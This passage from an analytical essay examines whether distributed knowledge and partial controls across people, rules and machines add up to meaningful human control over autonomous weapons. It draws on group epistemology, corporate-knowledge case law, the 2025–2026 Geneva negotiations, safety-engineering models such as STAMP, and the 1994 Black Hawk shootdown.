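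On Lackey's own account, a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, taken together, are not substantively incoherent. She would therefore deny that the strike board believes it should launch. Dunn thinks her demand for coherent reasons may rule out too much. He imagines security advisers who all think a country is stable, some because of its economy and others because of its politics. If the economy then collapses, it's unclear whether their shared belief should survive, although Lackey raises this sort of problem against her rivals.

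Despite these disagreements, all three accounts probably imply that the force did not believe the farmers' tractors were in danger. The members had not jointly accepted that they were, and no operative member believed it. List and Pettit's account could let specialists settle different questions on the force's behalf, but some procedure would still have to combine their findings. An agent in their sense also acts on its beliefs, and the force did not act as if it believed the tractors were in danger.

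The British philosopher Alexander Bird attributes knowledge to groups more readily. He imagines a scientist, Dr N., who publishes a discovery in an obscure journal that everyone then forgets. Bird thinks that science still knows the result because researchers can find it. Lackey objects that a group acts only through its members, so it can't act on something that none of them knows. She would say that the scientific community is merely in a position to know. Carter, in *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*, discusses another of her objections, which relies on the idea that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If an unread report is enough for a group to know something, it's hard to say whether the group still knows it when a second unread report contradicts the first. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* defends a middle position, on which some group knowledge doesn't reduce to what the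 members know but still depends on facts about them.

Bird's view would give a prosecutor only limited help. The prosecutor could say that the force knew about the snow fault even if the Tester had since left, because the record was there to find. But there was no record that the tractors in this box were in danger that day, so someone still had to draw that conclusion, and nobody did.

### The bank that knew too much

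American courts have tried out the idea that an organization knows the sum of what its employees know. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, cashed several cheques at once with a single teller at the same branch of the Bank of New England. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but together they came to more. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and the Bank of New England didn't report these.

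In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The bank complained that this let the jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. Bownes (1987), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the complaint and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge among departments.

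The case is weaker support for adding up employees' knowledge than this suggests. The jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, either because an employee did so or because the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer", and managers had received a memo about such transactions. So someone at the bank could have put the facts together, although the two head tellers and McDonough were all acquitted.

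Later courts have mostly refused to go further. In one case, a contractor called SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while working for companies with an interest in the answer. The government sued for fraud, and the trial judge let the jury combine all the employees' knowledge into one "collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit (2010), an appeals court in Washington, threw out the fraud verdict. The instruction would have let the jury find that SAIC knowingly made false claims even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court thought this amounted to punishing negligence as fraud. But the government could still win by another route, because a company whose structure kept it from learning the truth may have acted recklessly or in deliberate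 ignorance.

Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give a simple example of the problem. Employee A certifies to the government that there is no conflict of interest, while Employee B knows of one but has never heard of the certificate. Similarly, one employee of a weapons manufacturer could certify that its product has no known faults while another knows of a fault but not of the certificate. The company would then have said something false, but whether it lied is less clear. Courts have generally refused to find criminal intent by combining the knowledge of employees who were each innocent. When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric with violating pipeline safety rules, a judge allowed an indictment based on its employees' combined conduct, but at trial the jury could find that the company had acted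 wilfully only if a particular employee had.

Lawyers disagree about how widely judges accept the doctrine. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, says that most federal appeals courts have adopted it, while Diamantis says that most still require one employee who knew everything. Either way, prosecutors seldom use it, and in 2025 Justice Department officials said they wanted to concentrate on individual wrongdoing instead. Nobody can prosecute an armed force in this way, but the courts' reason for caution still applies. Saying that the force knew the tractors were in danger treats what may have been careless filing as if it were a decision to kill farmers.

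### Arranging to know, and arranging not to

We can instead ask what the force should have arranged to know. Diamantis proposes a sliding test based on how much effort an organization would need to bring the information together and how obvious the result would be to similar organizations. In the farmers' case, the effort looks small, because the force could have given mission planners a one-page list of known faults with each weapon. If other armed forces routinely hand out such lists, this force's failure to do so is hard to excuse. It would be easier to excuse if the force could have discovered the danger only by combining forty obscure measurements from a dozen databases.

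Elliott would look at what the organization's control system was built to take in. A thermostat only has to detect whether a room is too hot or too cold. Managers also have to ignore most of what happens below them, so they rely on routines that pass on what matters. If the law requires a bank to report large withdrawals, its routines must detect them. In the same way, a force that sends weapons out in winter needs a planning routine that accounts for the effects of snow. If it had one and the Tester ignored it, the Tester is more to blame, but if it had none, we should look at whoever designed the planning system.

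Some organizations prefer not to find out. Diamantis points out that an audit can help a company prevent crimes, but can also give it the knowledge that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal. Managers may therefore divide information among so many people that nobody knows all of it. An armed force has a similar temptation, because officials who learn of a fault may withdraw an expensive weapon from service.

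Diamantis's distinction largely removes the contradiction Elliott finds in accusing a company of both knowing something and avoiding knowing it. An organization can have the information while its managers prevent anyone from putting it together. This also explains why deliberately compartmentalizing information can be worse than filing it poorly. The people who set up the compartments needn't know about any particular fault, as long as they know that faults will occur and that the arrangement will keep knowledge of them from spreading.

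Armed forces also have good reasons for secrecy, though. An enemy who learned that a weapon can't recognize launchers in snow would move them in snow. So compartments alone don't prove bad faith. It would be more suspicious if good test results were shared freely while bad ones stayed secret, or if an officer refused a safe and easy way of warning the commanders who used the weapon. The Procurer's waiver deserves scrutiny for this reason, because a retest would have taken time but would also have revealed the fault to more people.

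### Weapons that change after the test

These problems get harder when the weapon's software changes. Suppose the Tester's report describes version 4, and the manufacturer then releases version 5, trained on more winter pictures. The update may have fixed the fault, or the weapon may now mistake snowploughs for launchers instead. Since nobody can know something false, the Tester may no longer know what the weapon does, despite having forgotten nothing. Pooling everyone's information wouldn't help until somebody tests the new version. A weapon that learns during use makes this worse, because copies with different experience may behave differently.

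The 2023 American directive on autonomous weapons calls for new testing after such changes. Testing takes people, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division was also short of staff. Fewer testers may still find the worst faults, but they will probably have less time to retest every update or explain the results to the units that need them.

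Reports from the field can reveal faults that testers missed, but only if someone collects them. Suppose the manufacturer promised an average of no more than one false identification per 500 flights. Three units fly the weapon 50 times each, and each sees one false identification. At the promised rate, a unit would have about a one in ten chance of seeing at least one in 50 flights, so each unit can reasonably put it down to bad luck. But the chance of three or more in 150 flights would be less than one in 250. Together, the units have strong evidence that the weapon is worse than promised, even though none of them overlooked anything.

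A shared database would not be enough, because people don't read everything they have access to. Halpern and Moses note that the differences between distributed and common knowledge disappear for processors that share one memory, if their knowledge is based on what it contains. Planning software could partly make up for what people don't read by comparing known faults with the weather and with what is in the box, and warning the commander before launch. The warnings would have to be selective, since a commander who gets two hundred before every mission will soon ignore them all. Somebody then has to decide which faults are serious enough to show, and a future inquiry may well start with that decision.

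## Do many partial human controls add up to meaningful control?

Everyone in the farmers' case had some control. The Designer chose the training images, the Procurer decided whether to retest, the Commander set the box, and the Operator had ten minutes to call off the attack. Armed forces have rarely relied on one person watching one weapon, though people who demand meaningful human control often picture that. If partial controls can add up to meaningful control, a force might use an autonomous weapon responsibly even though nobody controls it alone. They didn't add up in the farmers' case, so it helps to ask what was missing.

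### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most influential definition of the required control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They took the idea of guidance control, which responds to reasons, and extended it from a person's own conduct to machines. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

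1. Tracking: the system demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many levels, programs and devices lie between a human being and the final effect.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of those effects.

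"Moral reasons" here include ordinary facts that matter morally. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of an object being a tank.

Several people can supply the reasons that a system tracks. Suppose a ministry's lawyers want a weapon to stay away from hospitals, its engineers want it to break off when dirt covers the camera, and a commander wants it back by dusk because shepherds bring their flocks home then. Programmers encode these as a map of forbidden areas, a confidence threshold and a timer. If the weapon keeps to all three, it tracks the reasons of people who may never have met. An organization can also supply reasons, through rules of engagement that outlast the officers who wrote them.

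The system can also include more than the weapon. The software in the farmers' case couldn't respond to the value of a farmer's life, but a planning office that kept the weapon on the ground in snow would have responded to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still doubted that autonomous weapons could meet the tracking condition. As Wood reports, they thought such weapons couldn't follow the reasoning that international law requires, or adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings.

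### Can two people share the understanding?

Tracing is more demanding for a large organization, because it requires a particular person to meet both parts. The Tester came close to meeting part (a) after seeing what the weapon does to tractors in snow, but may have thought the job ended with the test record. The Commander met part (b), since anyone who orders an attack expects to answer for it, but didn't know about the fault.

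Between them, they covered most of the condition, but the definition requires the same person to meet both parts. That requirement makes sense because someone who understands a danger may do nothing about it if they don't see it as theirs to prevent, and someone who expects the blame won't know what to do if they don't understand the danger.

The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet. The test record existed, so perhaps the Commander was in a position to read it. But if an unread record is enough, almost any tested weapon meets the condition. It seems fairer to say that people are in a position to understand something only if they could have learned it with the effort reasonably expected of them in their job.

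Requiring one person to understand everything would also be too strict. A surgeon may know little about how an anaesthetic works, and the anaesthetist couldn't perform the operation, but they can treat a patient safely because each knows when to warn the other. Similarly, the Commander didn't need to understand the training images, but did need to know that the weapon misidentifies tractors as launchers in snow.

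So people can divide the technical understanding among themselves, but someone still has to judge whether this weapon is safe enough to use here today. A board could make that judgement together if it discussed the launch itself. The strike board that voted only on separate conditions did not discuss the launch, so it never made that judgement.

### Control in the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces shared control over attacks among many people long before autonomous weapons. She criticized the debate for focusing on one operator and one weapon, and examined the whole process by which armed forces choose and attack targets, which NATO doctrine divides into six phases.

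| Phase | What people do | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims and restrictions | Which effects are worth seeking, and within what limits |
| 2. Target development | Analysts and lawyers examine possible targets | Whether an object is a lawful target |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners compare weapons and estimate civilian losses | Which weapon to use, and how much force |
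| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander approves targets and assigns units | Whether the attack goes ahead |
| 5. Planning and execution | The unit plans the mission, checks the situation and attacks | The time and direction of the attack, and whether to abort it |
| 6. Assessment | Staff examine the results | Whether to attack again, and what to change |

A pilot might drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a compound that analysts identified weeks earlier. She uses coordinates someone else worked out, and she can't see whether a family has moved in. Nobody would call the bomb autonomous, but most of the control over who dies lies in phases 2 to 4. If we looked only at the pilot, we would have to say that many ordinary air strikes lack meaningful human control.

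This is hard to dispute as a description of modern air war, but it doesn't show that divided control is good enough, since the pilot's bomb might hit the family. An autonomous weapon also removes part of the process. In the farmers' case, nobody carried out phase 2 for the convoy itself. Analysts and lawyers might have spent days checking a fixed target, but the software identified the convoy in flight.

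In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum propose a way to find such holes. They divide oversight into a grid of nine boxes, one for each combination of stage (before, during or after a weapon's use) and layer (the technology, the people who work with it, or the institutions that govern both). Before use, for example, engineers test the software, soldiers train with it and officials review its legality. During use, an abort link belongs to the technical layer and an alert operator to the human one. Afterwards, investigators need flight records, and someone must explain the attack to a body, such as a court or parliament, that can question and judge the explanation.

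They applied the framework to the Dutch armed forces' existing control instruments and found two main gaps. In the farmers' case, the abort link would fill one box for only a quarter of the flight. The framework is less useful for finding faults between boxes. The farmers' force could have listed a design review, a test and an approval under "before", and the Commander would still not have learned of the snow fault. Oversight after an attack also comes too late for its victims, though it may prevent another attack.

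### Limits set beforehand

Wood defends weapons that nobody watches after launch. He thinks the tracking condition demands too much of machines, and gives the example of a smart thermostat that adjusts an office to its owner's clothing. The owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a colleague with a medical condition is coming and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat fails to track a moral reason, but Wood thinks the owner still controls it and was just forgetful. In the same way, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it criminally.

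These examples show that a person can be to blame for a machine that can't recognize moral reasons, but they are less convincing about what meaningful control requires. People who demand meaningful control want to prevent wrongful deaths as well as have someone to blame for them, and it doesn't help the sick colleague that the owner could have set a different temperature that morning. If the tracking condition applies to the owner and the thermostat together, it correctly identifies the problem, which is that the colleague's illness had no influence on the temperature.

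Wood's positive proposal doesn't depend on the thermostat. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that control in the policy loop can be enough, and describes several ways to exercise it:

- Hardware: a weapon with one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.
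- Area and time: users can choose places and hours in which they don't expect civilians.
- Targeting parameters: users can require several sensors to agree, raise the confidence threshold or upload a list of markings that the weapon must not attack.

One of Wood's examples closely resembles the farmers' case. An anti-tank weapon recognizes its targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Wood suggests keeping it away from farmland, or using it at night, when tanks may be out but farmers probably aren't. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the user still controlled the weapon, though not everything that followed, and knowingly took a risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.

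Wood also points out that requiring control over each attack would rule out systems that shoot down incoming missiles, which often have to fire too fast for anyone to approve each shot. He argues that a person who approves whatever a computer recommends may exercise less control than someone who sets careful limits and then lets the weapon operate on its own. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to judge control by who gives the final approval.

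Wood's defence applies only if users act in good faith and the weapon doesn't learn in the field. Most importantly, users must understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood's careful user knows that the weapon can't recognize farm machinery. The Commander set a box and a kind of target, as Wood recommends, but didn't know about the snow fault. So even by Wood's standard, the Commander probably lacked meaningful control.

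Wood moves control to the planning stage, where armed forces divide the work among many people. He acknowledges that procedures can distribute control, but he usually writes as if whoever deploys the weapon knows its faults and sets the limits, when in a real force someone has to get that knowledge to the planner.

### Rules for different weapons

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, make the required control depend on the weapon and its use. They think human control has three purposes. A person should be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, someone must be accountable for violations of the law, and decisions about killing should remain with moral agents. In *Autonomy in Weapons Systems and Its Meaningful Human Control* (2021) they defend what they call a differentiated and prudential approach. It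 draws on five levels of control that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey had described:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting an attack.
2. A person chooses from targets that a program suggests.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

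Amoroso and Tamburrini would require strict control by default and permit less only under agreed rules that take into account the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. A system that protects a base from incoming rockets might operate at level 4, because people can't approve each interception in time and the targets are objects in a fairly predictable setting. The weapon in the farmers' case searched farmland for vehicles, operating at level 4 for ten minutes and at level 5 for thirty. Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach gives little support for allowing that.

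They agree with Wood that context matters, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. This helps when many people are involved, because an officer who hasn't heard about the snow fault can still follow a rule that somebody must approve each target.

However, a person with five seconds to veto an attack may do little more than watch it. Enemy jamming can also turn a level 3 or 4 weapon into a level 5 weapon, unless the weapon is programmed to return or shut down when the link fails. Limits set beforehand would still be necessary.

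### Five checks

Defenders of distributed control often rely on a simple idea, which is that each person may miss an error but it is unlikely that everyone will. Suppose five people check a planned attack, each catches 60% of dangerous errors, and whether one misses an error tells us nothing about whether the others will. An error gets through only if all five miss it:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01024

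That is about 1%, much better than a single excellent checker who catches 95%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all five rely on the same false data, such as an old map that shows a school as a barracks, and that none of them can then see the error. The rest of the time they work as before:

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.01024) ≈ 0.307

So they now miss about 31%. Out of a thousand errors, roughly 307 would get through instead of 10.

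More checkers would hardly help. Ten would still miss just over 30% of errors, because they would all be looking at the same map. Reducing the chance of shared false data from 30% to 10% would lower the miss rate to about 11% with the original five. If each checker's 60% catch rate already includes the cases in which the data are bad, each must catch about 86% of errors when the data are good, but together they would still miss 30%.

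Checkers can also become careless because they trust each other. If each of five checkers catches only 40% of errors because the other four are also checking, together they will miss almost 8%, even with perfect data. These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary with the task. But a list of signatures doesn't show how many independent checks were made.

The arithmetic also assumes that all five people are looking for the same error. In the farmers' case, each person was checking something different and nobody had the job of checking how the separate facts combined, so the danger would have remained even if all five had done their own checks perfectly.

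### When partial controls add up

Four conditions seem necessary for partial controls to amount to meaningful control over an attack:

1. Coverage: someone has the task of making each critical decision, with moral as well as military reasons in view. This includes deciding whether facts that are harmless separately are dangerous together.
2. Independence: people who are supposed to catch each other's errors don't all rely on the same source.
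3. Communication: what one person learns reaches whoever needs it in time.
4. Power to stop: someone who receives this information has the authority and the means to prevent or stop the attack.

Coverage failed first because the Procurer thought that using the weapon in snow was someone else's decision, and the Commander had no reason to think there was a separate decision to make. Both helped create the danger to tractors without deliberately accepting it.

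If the Commander and the Operator both relied on the weapon's approval, they were also not independent safeguards, because neither would have noticed if the approval was wrong. A planner who compared the test record with the weather forecast would have been a more useful check than a third officer who trusted the approval.

Communication failed because the Tester's result never reached anyone who knew about the snow and the tractors. The fourth condition was partly met, because the Commander could have kept the weapon on the ground and the Operator could have called it back early in the flight. But the people who could stop the attack lacked the information they needed, and after ten minutes nobody could stop it.

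Better performance on one condition can make up for some weakness in another. If the Tester's warning had reached the Commander before launch, the farmers would probably have lived even with a ten-minute abort window. If the Operator had been able to see the convoy and abort until the end, the missing warning might not have mattered. An artillery shell can't turn back either, but less can change in the minutes before it lands than during a forty-minute search. The case for letting someone stop a weapon late in its flight is stronger when it flies longer and its users know less about the area.

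An individualist may object that the fourth condition brings back the single controller whom distributed control was supposed to replace. The objection is partly right, because a person who receives the relevant warnings and can stop the attack also seems to meet the tracing condition. But that person does not control all the work behind the attack and depends on others for nearly everything they know. Different people can also have the power to stop the attack at different times, as the Commander and the Operator did.

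The four conditions also don't guarantee good decisions. A force could satisfy the last three and use them only to save fuel. The people in it must also look for civilians and care what happens to them, which is why the first condition refers to moral reasons.

### The text in Geneva

Governments have debated a similar problem at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Its negotiators no longer use the phrase "meaningful human control". The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it said states should ensure throughout a weapon's life cycle. It also required states to take the rules into account in design, development and use.

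The draft contained many of the limits that Wood recommends. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. To deal with divided knowledge, they should test weapons in realistic conditions, review significant modifications, and train commanders and operators to understand what the weapons can and can't do. The draft also required states to ensure individual accountability, with a responsible chain of human command.

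The farmers' force would have satisfied some of this, since it set a box, a time limit and a type of target. The draft allowed a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism as an alternative to timely deactivation, so the short abort window might not have violated it. But those responsible for using a weapon should be able to adequately anticipate its effects, and the Commander couldn't.

The wording about foresight had already become weaker. An earlier version, which Wood quotes, called for effects that were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for the weapon's use. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants wanted the December draft to restore the language on predictability, reliability and traceability.

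The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch writes in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted version dropped those terms, along with references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes. Reuters reports in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

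Some mention of the life cycle remained. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. In an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he mentions measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects. But because the text doesn't explicitly mention design and development, it is harder to use against the Designer for omitting snow pictures than against the Commander for deciding to launch.

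Procurement matters too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held a briefing on it during the March session, and the UNODA programme described it as the phase in which armed forces carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. In the farmers' case, the Procurer waived the retest during this phase.

States also disagree about what the adopted words require. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the experts adopted the report that it did not read the words as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Wood and Ekelhof could accept that reading. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting, saying that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. If states may do so, they could count almost any collection of partial controls as sufficient.

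The review conference met in November to decide what to do with this work. By then nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings during the week. On 21 November, after negotiating all night, the 128 parties settled for the two-year mandate to develop an instrument, which leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

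António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block a treaty in 2028.

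## How do engineers model control that is spread over people, machines and rules?

An armed force needs to find the gaps between its offices before they get someone killed, whatever states agree in 2028. Safety engineers have worked on the same problem in chemical plants, airlines and hospitals. They treat people, machines, rules and organizations as a single "sociotechnical system" and ask who at each level has to prevent what.

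### From government to operator

Much of this work starts from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who described a hierarchy of control in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Governments pass laws, regulators turn them into rules, companies turn the rules into policies, managers make plans, and staff carry out the plans while running a dangerous process. Instructions go down the hierarchy and reports go up. Control can fail in either direction, for instance when a ministry never hears how soldiers use the equipment it bought.

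Rasmussen also thought that such systems tend to drift towards accidents. People look for ways to save money and effort, and because each shortcut works, they move closer to the limit of what is safe without seeing where it is. One of his examples was the 1987 ferry disaster that Pettit discusses. Different people made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision made sense on its own, but nobody could see how little room for error the decisions left when combined.

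### Control loops

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on Rasmussen's work. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that older methods assume accidents happen because a component fails, so that reliable components make a safe system. She thinks this was true of fairly simple machines but not of complex systems, where people can die even when every part works as its designers intended.

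Her alternative is called STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is a safety constraint, such as "fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft". Accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraints adequately. Enforcing one takes a control loop with four parts:

- A controller, which can be a person, a program or a whole office.
- The controller's model of the process, meaning its picture of what it controls and how that behaves.
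- Commands.
- Feedback, which keeps the picture up to date.

An air traffic controller has a mental picture of where the aircraft are, tells pilots to climb or turn, and watches the radar. If the radar is wrong, she can give a sensible order that causes a collision. The people who train her and write her procedures are also controllers, one level up, and they need feedback about how she really works.

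In the farmers' case, the Commander's model of the weapon was wrong because the Commander assumed that an approved weapon would work in snow. The Tester's record was feedback that could have corrected this model, but the record went to the people buying the weapon, not to the people planning missions.

### Looking for unsafe commands

STAMP can explain an accident afterwards. Leveson's method for finding hazards beforehand is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them, and then draws the control structure. Next comes a list of the ways in which each command could be unsafe. There are four:

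1. Nobody gives the command when safety requires it.
2. Someone gives it when it is unsafe.
3. Someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Here is a short version for the loitering weapon, with three commands.

| Command | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict use in snow (Procurer) | The weapon enters service with no restriction | Commanders switch to a cruder weapon that kills more people | The restriction reaches units after the launch | Someone lifts it before a retest |
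| Launch (Commander) | No danger to farmers, though the launchers survive | Snow is falling and there are tractors in the box | The launch comes before the Analyst's report | The search goes on after the report is out of date |
| Abort (Operator) | The weapon attacks the convoy | The weapon comes down on a house | The command comes after the tenth minute | Doesn't apply to a single signal |

Finally, the analyst asks how each unsafe command could come about. A competent commander might launch in snow with tractors in the box because the planning forms don't list known faults, or because analysts report enemy vehicles but not farm vehicles. Each answer suggests a new constraint, such as "nobody launches in snow until someone has checked the box for tractors", and somebody has to be given the job of enforcing it.

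The force could have filled in this table before buying the weapon, but STPA relies on the analyst to supply the facts. An analyst who never thought of snow would have written "given when unsafe: civilians are in the box", which is true but too general to help much. The method also gives no probabilities, so the force would still have to decide which of several hundred scenarios to worry about.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

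The best-known application of STAMP to a military accident is to a friendly fire incident that involved no autonomous weapon. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people on board died, including British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. Two detailed accounts are GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), which reviews the official investigations, and *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey.

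Since 1991 a coalition had kept Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect the Kurds. Fighters went in first each day to check this no-fly zone for hostile aircraft. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, tracked and directed the coalition's aircraft from over Turkey. The Army's Black Hawk helicopters carried officials to Kurdish villages. By 1994 the Army and the Air Force were following procedures that no longer matched.

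| | Black Hawks | F-15s |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the zone | Had an exemption from waiting for the fighters | Believed no friendly aircraft would be there before them |
| Radio frequency | The one for flights on the way to the zone | The one for flights inside the zone |
| Radio equipment | No protection against jamming | Anti-jamming radios, with no instruction to switch to a compatible mode for Black Hawks |
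| First identification code | 42, for outside the zone | 52, for inside the zone |
| Helicopter flight times | Changed from day to day | Not in the pilots' orders |

The helicopters checked in with the AWACS, stopped at Zakhu and flew on towards Irbil, deep inside the zone. The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters entered. Two minutes later the lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, picked up a low, slow aircraft on his radar. He queried it electronically and got no friendly reply on the first code. A second, more secure system showed a friendly reply for about a second. He reported the contact to the AWACS, where a controller said that nothing was there. When Wickson called again, a controller said he now had a radar return at that spot, but did not say that it might be friendly.

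Wickson flew past the helicopters and looked at them for three or four seconds. He checked a book of aircraft pictures and decided that they were Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used. He asked his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, to confirm. May had looked for two or three seconds and answered "tally two", which he later said meant only that he saw two helicopters. Wickson took it as a yes, and each pilot fired one missile.

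Nobody has explained why the electronic queries failed. The president of the accident board blamed the helicopters for using the wrong code, but a later Air Force analysis found that the F-15s should have received a reply to some of the queries the pilots described, whatever code the helicopters used.

### The radar aircraft's crew

The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had left Zakhu, but its members were flying together for the first time and had done only one of the two simulator sessions they needed. That session used outdated maps and a list of friendly aircraft that left out Black Hawks. The controller for traffic on the way to the zone never handed the helicopters over to the controller for the zone itself. He thought they were still near the border because the pilots had given their destination by a code name that he didn't look up.

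When the helicopters flew behind mountains, they faded from the radar and the crew dropped the "H" that marked them on the screens. Before they dropped it, the surveillance officer had put an arrow on the Senior Director's screen to ask about the symbol, but the Senior Director didn't respond and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. Two experts were on board to help the new crew, but one was on a break in the galley and the other was napping.

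The AWACS also carried an officer, the Airborne Command Element, who could have stopped the attack. He knew that the F-15s were going to inspect the aircraft, but he expected the pilots to ask before firing and did not know how fast they would act. About a week earlier, another officer in the same role had called off an F-15 attack, and pilots had complained that he was too cautious.

### Practical drift

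Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations, called the underlying process practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Headquarters writes rules for a whole operation, in which every unit depends on the others. On most days the units hardly affect each other, so each adjusts the rules to suit its own work. The adjustments are sensible and nothing goes wrong, but each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules. On the rare day when two units suddenly depend on each other, both act on assumptions that have long been false.

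For example, the helicopters usually stayed close to the border and left again soon, so handing them to a second controller and back wasted time, and crews stopped doing it. That was safe until the day the helicopters flew to Irbil. Leveson and colleagues largely agree with Snook about drift, but they disagree about why the handover was missed. Snook blamed a broken computer terminal, which kept the two controllers from sitting next to each other. They reply that crews didn't hand helicopters over even when both controllers were in their usual seats.

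Drift explains the AWACS crew's behavior better than the pilots'. According to GAO, the director of air operations had only days earlier repeated the rule that F-15 pilots should report an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, so the rule hadn't been forgotten.

### Fourteen officers

The Air Force investigated fourteen officers. One was court-martialed, one received a formal reprimand without a trial, nine received administrative letters, and three received nothing.

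The officer who stood trial was Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS Senior Director. He was charged with dereliction of duty, according to GAO, which reviewed the trial records (Leveson and colleagues say the charge was negligent homicide). Wang argued that his screen hadn't identified the helicopters as friendly. He said the crew had dropped the symbol because they no longer knew where the helicopters were and didn't want to send commanders on the ground a false picture. The court acquitted him.

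The reasons others were not tried illustrate the problem of many hands. An inquiry officer advised against charging the AWACS officers with negligent homicide because the pilots' mistake was an independent act that the crew couldn't have foreseen. May faced a charge of negligent homicide, but the investigating officer recommended dropping it. He thought Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered, which relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Wickson testified at May's hearing under immunity that covered only his testimony. Prosecutors could still have used other evidence against him, but he never faced charges. Both pilots received letters of reprimand.

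In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing at which victims' families spoke, the Air Force Chief of Staff added negative evaluations to the records of seven officers, including the general who commanded the task force. He disqualified the two pilots from flying for three years and barred three of the AWACS officers, including Wang, who had been acquitted, from controlling aircraft for at least as long. The Pentagon refused to let GAO interview the officers who had decided on the charges, so GAO couldn't rule out improper pressure on them.

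### What the control structure shows

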